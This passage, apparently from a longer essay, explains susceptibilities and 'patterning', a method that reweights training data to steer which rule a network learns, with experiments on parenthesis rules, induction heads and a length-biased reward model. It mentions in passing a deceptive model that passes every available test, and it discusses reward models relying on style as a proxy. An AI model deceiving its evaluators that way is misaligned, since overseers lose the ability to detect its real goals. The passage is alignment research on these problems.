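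About half of the clusters (259) matched a feature found by sparse autoencoders, a separate method that decomposes a network's activations. Those features came from a model five times as large, and Gordon and colleagues caution against reading much into the exact rate. Tokens in the same cluster also remained neighbors in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, far more than random groups of tokens did. But when Gordon and colleagues ran the clustering on the larger models themselves, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. One reason they suggest is that sampling becomes harder in larger models. This is plausible, since Ji and colleagues found walks that left the neighborhood of the trained weights in Pythia-1B.

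The persistence of the clusters is encouraging for the method but less helpful for comparing goals, because clusters that appear in every model trained on similar text may reflect the text more than any one model. Different goals can arise from the same training data, so distinguishing them would require finding clusters that differ between models.

### Collisions and lattices

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, applied the method outside language. Instead of mixing in a second dataset, they chose a quantity ψ(x) that describes each example and gave more weight to examples where it is high:

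q_h(x) ∝ q(x)·e^(h·ψ(x)).

The change in loss is then the covariance of ψ with the loss across examples. The susceptibility is minus the covariance of this change with the observable.

Hitchcock and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the movement of particles in a box, with the total force of the collisions as ψ. They expected the attention heads to matter because only the heads pass information between particles. For the observable that varies only the attention heads, the susceptibility was positive early in training, so additional collisions would have raised the average loss. Later it quickly became negative as the model's errors on colliding particles dropped. When all the weights could vary, the susceptibility stayed flat, so the observable for the whole network would not have revealed the transition on its own.

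Their other experiment tested a prediction by training new models. A transformer learned to generate 16-by-16 grids in which occupied squares connect the bottom to the top. Some squares must be occupied to complete the connection, and Hitchcock and colleagues isolated the part of the susceptibility that comes from the loss on those squares. They used it to predict that the model would learn to make connections more easily from sparsely occupied grids. The new models did learn faster when trained on more sparse grids, and more slowly when trained on more dense ones. The loss and the size of its gradient did not predict this as clearly. Hitchcock and colleagues did not systematically vary the sampler's settings, so it is unclear how much these results depend on them.

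### Responses of behavior

An observable can also describe behavior instead of a part of the network. If it is the loss on a test example z, and we give more weight to a training example z′, the susceptibility is

−Cov(ℓ_z, ℓ_z′).

Statisticians call this a Bayesian influence function. Hitchcock and colleagues note that Kreer and others have proposed a version computed near one set of trained weights to trace a model's behavior back to its training examples. Classical influence functions estimate the same kind of effect by inverting the matrix of second derivatives. The two methods agree in the model with one weight. If the losses on z and z′ are d·w and c·w, their covariance is cd/(nk), and multiplying the susceptibility by n gives −cd/k, which matches the classical formula. Here c and d are the slopes of the losses and k is the curvature. The classical formula fails when k is zero. The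 Bayesian version still gives a finite answer if a prior or a pull toward the trained weights limits how far w can move, though the answer then depends on the strength of that pull.

Observables of this kind can distinguish an intended criterion from a proxy. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) studies a reward model with 9 billion parameters, which scores answers to questions. In one set of test pairs, the longer or more heavily formatted answer is the better one, and in another it is the worse one. A model that relies on style has a low loss on the first set and a high loss on the second. The susceptibilities of these two losses show which training examples would increase or reduce the model's reliance on style. *Patterning* inverts the matrix of susceptibilities to choose new weights for the training data.

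### What the mouse's susceptibilities could show

The behavioral map from goals to parameters required someone to choose the situations in which two networks must act alike. Susceptibilities could help with this choice because they show which situations a given model treats alike.

For the mouse, x could be a maze and y one of the moves available at a fork. We can compute χ_xy for either move without specifying which is correct. The reasoning of Gordon and colleagues implies that a network that ignores the cheese should have similar susceptibilities for mazes that differ only in the cheese's position, while a network that uses the cheese, whether to seek it or to avoid it, should have different susceptibilities for them. Groups of mazes with similar susceptibilities could then define a behavior that we might not have thought to test.

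As with the behavioral loss, some of the mazes would have to come from outside the training distribution. Giving more weight to training mazes with a high ψ cannot replace these mazes, because if the cheese is always in the corner during training, its distance from the corner is always 0.

The two-feature model with output a²x₁ + b·x₂ shows how much a susceptibility depends on the observable and on the size of the neighborhood. Suppose the samples stay on the curve of zero training loss, b = 1 − a², around the proxy solution at a = 0, and that a is normally distributed with standard deviation s. The new data have independent features and the target x₁, so they favor the intended goal. On the curve, ΔL = 2(1 − a²)². If the observable is a, the susceptibility is zero, because increases and decreases in a have the same effect on the loss. If it is a², the share of the output that comes from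 x₁, the susceptibility is

8s⁴ − 24s⁶.

At s = 0.1 this is 0.00078, and at s = 0.3 it is 0.047, about 60 times as large. Both are positive, so a little of the new data would increase the use of x₁. But at s = 0.1 the intended solutions, at a = 1 and a = −1, are ten standard deviations away, and the samples practically never reach them. The susceptibility shows which way the proxy solution would begin to move, but not when the posterior would shift from it to the intended one.

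Actual training may also respond differently from the posterior. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that susceptibilities describe a posterior around the current weights, not what happens when training continues. It adds that the framework provides no independent training runs, so one can't compare the variation between runs with the differences between checkpoints. The lattice experiment is some evidence that the predicted direction can hold in real training, but it used a single task and a small model.

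Susceptibilities can't be used to rank two goals by complexity, even if they are known exactly. A susceptibility can show that a certain kind of data would constrain a head more tightly, but a network that seeks the corner and one that seeks the cheese could respond to the same data in opposite ways and still have the same learning coefficient.

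## Can training data be reweighted to move a model from one solution to another?

Susceptibilities predict how a small change in the training data will move a set of observables. Patterning reverses this calculation by starting with the desired change in the observables and solving for a change in the data that would produce it. Wang and Murfet introduced the method in *Patterning*, where they retrained networks on data chosen this way and checked whether the predicted change occurred.

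### Solving for the data

Let χ be the response matrix, now with a row for each observable and a column for each training example. If dh lists small changes in the weights of the examples, the posterior averages of the observables change by

dμ = χ·dh,

apart from a constant factor. There are usually far more examples than observables, so many different reweightings produce the same dμ. Wang and Murfet choose the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is

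dh = χ†·dμ,

where χ† is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse of χ. If no reweighting produces the desired change exactly, this formula gives one that comes as close as possible.

For example, suppose solutions A and B fit three training examples equally well. Extra weight on the first example raises A's estimated complexity at a rate of 2 and lowers B's at a rate of 1. Extra weight on the second lowers A's at a rate of 1 and raises B's at a rate of 2, and extra weight on the third lowers both at a rate of 1. To lower A's estimated complexity by 1 and raise B's by 1, the formula subtracts 1/3 from the first example's weight, adds 1/3 to the second's and leaves the third's unchanged.

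*Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) describes this as a linearized solution, since the matrix contains only initial rates of change. A reweighting large enough to be useful may have effects that the matrix does not predict.

### Speeding up and delaying a circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, in the small language model that Baker and colleagues studied. Their target was the direction that separates this circuit from the other heads. For this target, the pseudo-inverse changes each token's weight in proportion to the token's score along that direction.

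In practice, Wang and Murfet used a simpler rule. They multiplied the loss on tokens with a strong score for repeated sequences by 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the setting. They left the loss unchanged on tokens at the other end of the scale and used intermediate multipliers for tokens in between. They trained four models with each setting.

Induction heads hardly formed with a multiplier of 0. They formed earlier and became stronger with a multiplier of 2 or 4. Models trained with the ordinary weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with a multiplier of 4 often had three.

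The susceptibilities picked out the relevant tokens without anybody writing a rule to find them. This is more informative than the network's failure to learn to continue repeated sequences, which is unsurprising when training ignores its errors on them. Setting the multiplier to 0 also had side effects, changing how the heads responded to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets, and raising the loss on ordinary text. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much compute as training the model.

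### Two rules for parentheses

The next experiment is closer to a choice between goals. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained small transformers to label sequences of up to 40 parentheses as true or false. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols of a sequence of length n. The training data fit two rules:

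- *Equal-Count* labels a sequence true if o(n) = c(n).
- *Nested* labels it true if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j.

The sequence "(()())" satisfies both Equal-Count and Nested. The sequence "())(" satisfies only Equal-Count, because its second closing parenthesis has no partner before it. Li and colleagues left all sequences of that kind out of the training data, so every training sequence satisfies both rules or neither. They then tested the networks on the omitted sequences. A network that follows Nested rejects all of them, which they scored as 100% accuracy, and a network that follows Equal-Count accepts all of them and scores 0%.

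Most of their 270 networks clustered around one rule or the other. A few single-layer networks instead judged the unfamiliar sequences by the first symbol alone, even though that rule would have mislabeled some of the training data. Which rule a network learned depended partly on its design. Single-layer networks never learned Nested. A penalty on large weights made Equal-Count more common in networks with one or three layers, but Nested more common in networks with two. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on such settings. This agrees with the two-feature model, where moving the square from one weight to the other reversed the ranking of the two goals.

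### Choosing the rule through its complexity

Both rules fit the training data, so by the free energy argument the posterior should favor the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore used two observables, the rise in training loss near a network that follows Nested and the rise near one that follows Equal-Count. To favor one rule, they looked for training sequences that would lower its estimated LLC relative to the other's.

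In the case with solutions A and B, the change in each training example's weight was proportional to the difference between that example's two susceptibilities. The same is true here if the two rows of the matrix have the same sum of squares. Wang and Murfet also assume that the rows are uncorrelated, but the result holds without this assumption.

They measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training sequences in 30 of Li and colleagues' networks, then compared the three networks that scored highest on the left-out sequences with the three that scored lowest. Susceptibilities differed widely between these two groups for two kinds of sequence, both of which Nested and Equal-Count label false. An "almost nested" sequence is a correctly nested one followed by two extra closing parentheses, such as "(())))". Giving these more weight should raise the LLC of Nested. In an "almost equal" sequence,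 the two counts differ by two, and the closing parentheses are ahead for at least as much of the sequence as the opening ones. Giving these more weight should raise the LLC of Equal-Count.

The original data contained 100,000 true and 100,000 false sequences. Wang and Murfet made one new dataset by replacing 36,600 of the original false sequences with almost nested ones, and another by replacing about two thirds of the original false sequences with almost equal ones. They estimated the LLCs of 15 existing networks on each dataset, and trained 100 new networks on each.

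| Training data | Estimated LLCs, compared with the original data | Mean accuracy of new networks on left-out sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 31.0% |
| More almost nested | much higher for Nested, about the same for Equal-Count | 0.4% |
| More almost equal | lower for both, especially Nested | 49.7% |

As predicted, the almost nested sequences made Nested more complex, and all 100 new networks learned Equal-Count. The almost equal sequences also shifted the outcome in the intended direction, but they lowered the complexity of Nested when they were meant to raise that of Equal-Count. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a linear approximation. The change was large for the almost nested sequences, which went from about 0.5% of random sequences to more than a third of the false examples.

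This is good evidence that susceptibilities can identify data that influence which rule a network learns, but weaker evidence that the learning coefficient is the reason. Strictly, reweighting cannot change the coefficient of a network that fits every training example perfectly, provided every example's weight stays positive. No nearby network can do better on any example, so its excess loss on each example is never negative. If, for example, the new weights are between 1/100 and 100 times the old ones, the total excess loss also changes by a factor between 1/100 and 100. By Lin's result, the two losses then have the same coefficient.

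The estimates can still change, because they come from sampling at a fixed noise level, where the steepness of the loss also affects the result. For example, replacing the loss w² with 100w² leaves the coefficient at 1/2 but adds about 2.3 to the free energy, regardless of the amount of data. Real networks fit the training data only approximately, so their coefficients might change somewhat. But the new sequences may have worked mostly by changing constant terms like this one.

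The coefficients alone also don't easily explain why the original data produced a mixture of rules. With equal losses and 200,000 examples, a difference of 1 between the coefficients would multiply the posterior odds by 200,000, so nearly every network should learn the same rule. Perhaps the coefficients were nearly equal, or constant terms made up for the difference. Training might also depend on a network's initial weights, which don't affect the posterior.

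### What this requires of rival goals

Both rules fit the added sequences, yet adding these sequences changed which rule the networks learned. The equivalent for the mouse would be to find mazes that have the cheese in the corner but still make the mouse more likely to learn to seek cheese.

Such mazes need not exist. In the two-feature model, the excess loss on a training example is x²(a² + b − 1)², where x is the value of both features. Reweighting the examples multiplies the total loss by a constant and affects the intended solution and the proxy in the same way, so the two rows of the susceptibility matrix are identical. The pseudo-inverse therefore gives no change in the data weighting when the target is to raise one solution's complexity and lower the other's by the same amount.

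The method also needs examples of both solutions. Wang and Murfet identified which rule each network followed by testing it on sequences outside the training data. If a deceptive model passed every available test, nobody could sort the networks into two groups this way, so there would be no separate rows to compare.

### A reward model that relies on length

Developers use the scores of a reward model as rewards when they train a language model further. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. If it gives the better answer the score r⁺ and the worse one r⁻, its loss on the pair is

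log(1 + e^(r⁻ − r⁺)).

Reward models tend to favor long and heavily formatted answers, so style is a real example of a proxy objective. In public datasets of preferences between pairs of answers, the longer answer is preferred 56% to 63% of the time, and reward models amplify this mild imbalance into a strong reliance on length.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues tried to reduce that reliance in a reward model based on Google's open language model Gemma 2 9B. They trained it on 74,508 pairs and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents each answer in three versions, which are short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In Easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in Normal comparisons the styles match, and in Hard comparisons the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The model was right in 87.6% of Easy comparisons but only 42.4% of Hard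 ones, which is worse than guessing.

The observables were the model's losses on the three groups, and the target was dμ = (2, −1, −2). This asks for a higher loss on Easy comparisons and a lower loss on Normal and Hard ones. Each training pair j received the weight

ρⱼ = 1 + α·(χ†dμ)ⱼ.

Wang and colleagues chose the target and α = 250 after trying several combinations. About 5.3% of the pairs received negative weights. For those pairs, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers and made the weight positive. They then retrained the reward model, starting again from Gemma.

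The table gives accuracies averaged over five training runs. It also includes a second, more detailed target and results on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with different questions.

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Target with three observables | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
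| Target with fifteen observables | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three observables, accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points (standard error 1.2) on Hard comparisons and fell by 14.0 on Easy ones. It also fell slightly on Normal comparisons, so the patterned model relied less on style but was no better at judging content. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy disappeared for ordinary chat, with about 66% on both, but hardly changed for computer code, where it was about 44 points. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a finished reward model, has raised Hard accuracy by up to 13.2 points in other models.

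### Tracing a side effect to the training pairs

The largest side effect involved harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Each comparison pairs a correct response that answers the question with a wrong one that refuses. Accuracy on the Easy version of these comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the new weights had penalized long, helpful answers when the alternative was a short refusal. In the training data, they found 2,112 pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred answer was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27% had negative weights. Swapping the answers in the negatively weighted pairs had trained the model to prefer the refusal.

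To test the explanation, they set the weights of all 2,112 pairs back to 1 and trained again. Accuracy on the alarming but harmless questions then fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, and the gain on Hard comparisons remained. These pairs, less than 3% of the data, therefore caused about two thirds of the collapse. This is strong evidence because it comes from an intervention on the suspected cause.

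The more detailed target addressed the same problem in advance with fifteen observables, one for each combination of five subject areas and three levels of difficulty. Accuracy on the alarming questions fell by only 1.7 points, and accuracy on Hard comparisons overall rose by 10.2. But RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 4.3 points, three times as much as with the simpler target.

Length alone does not account for the weights. When Wang and colleagues reweighted the pairs by the difference in word count, accuracy rose to 72.0% on Hard comparisons but dropped to 46.3% on Easy ones, and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points. They ran this test once and did not tune the strength of the reweighting, so a gentler version might do better.

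### Reusing the weights, and the limits of the test

Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU hours, so it would help to be able to reuse the resulting data weights for other models. Wang and colleagues applied the weights from the three-observable target to three other models without measuring any new susceptibilities. Accuracy on Hard comparisons rose by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, it rose by only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Llama started with a similar gap between Easy and Hard, so the effect of the weights depends on something the Gemma models share as well as on the data.

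The changes were much larger than the linear theory can justify. Taken literally, the formula requires the average Easy loss to rise by about 2 and the Hard loss to fall by the same amount. A model that scored both answers equally would have a loss of only 0.69. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and use the theory only to find a direction for the change. Experiments show that the direction still helps when the change is this large.

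Wang and colleagues also used the same RM-Bench questions to set the weights and to measure the improvement. RewardBench 2 is only a partial check, because they consulted it when choosing the targets. The more detailed target raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench but lowered it further on RewardBench 2, as we would expect if some of the added detail was specific to RM-Bench. Computing the weights from half of the RM-Bench questions and testing on the other half would be more convincing.

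The fifteen observables are losses on test questions, not learning coefficients, so the experiment supports the link between training data and behavior but doesn't compare the complexity of any two solutions. *Patterning* proposes that reward models rely on length partly because models that do so occupy a simpler region of parameter space, but neither paper tests this. A more direct explanation is that length and formatting help predict the preferred answer in the training pairs, so a model that uses them can reach a lower loss. Complexity might still explain why reward models exaggerate a mild imbalance in the data. Testing this would require estimating the LLC of two reward models with about the same training loss, only one of which relies on length.
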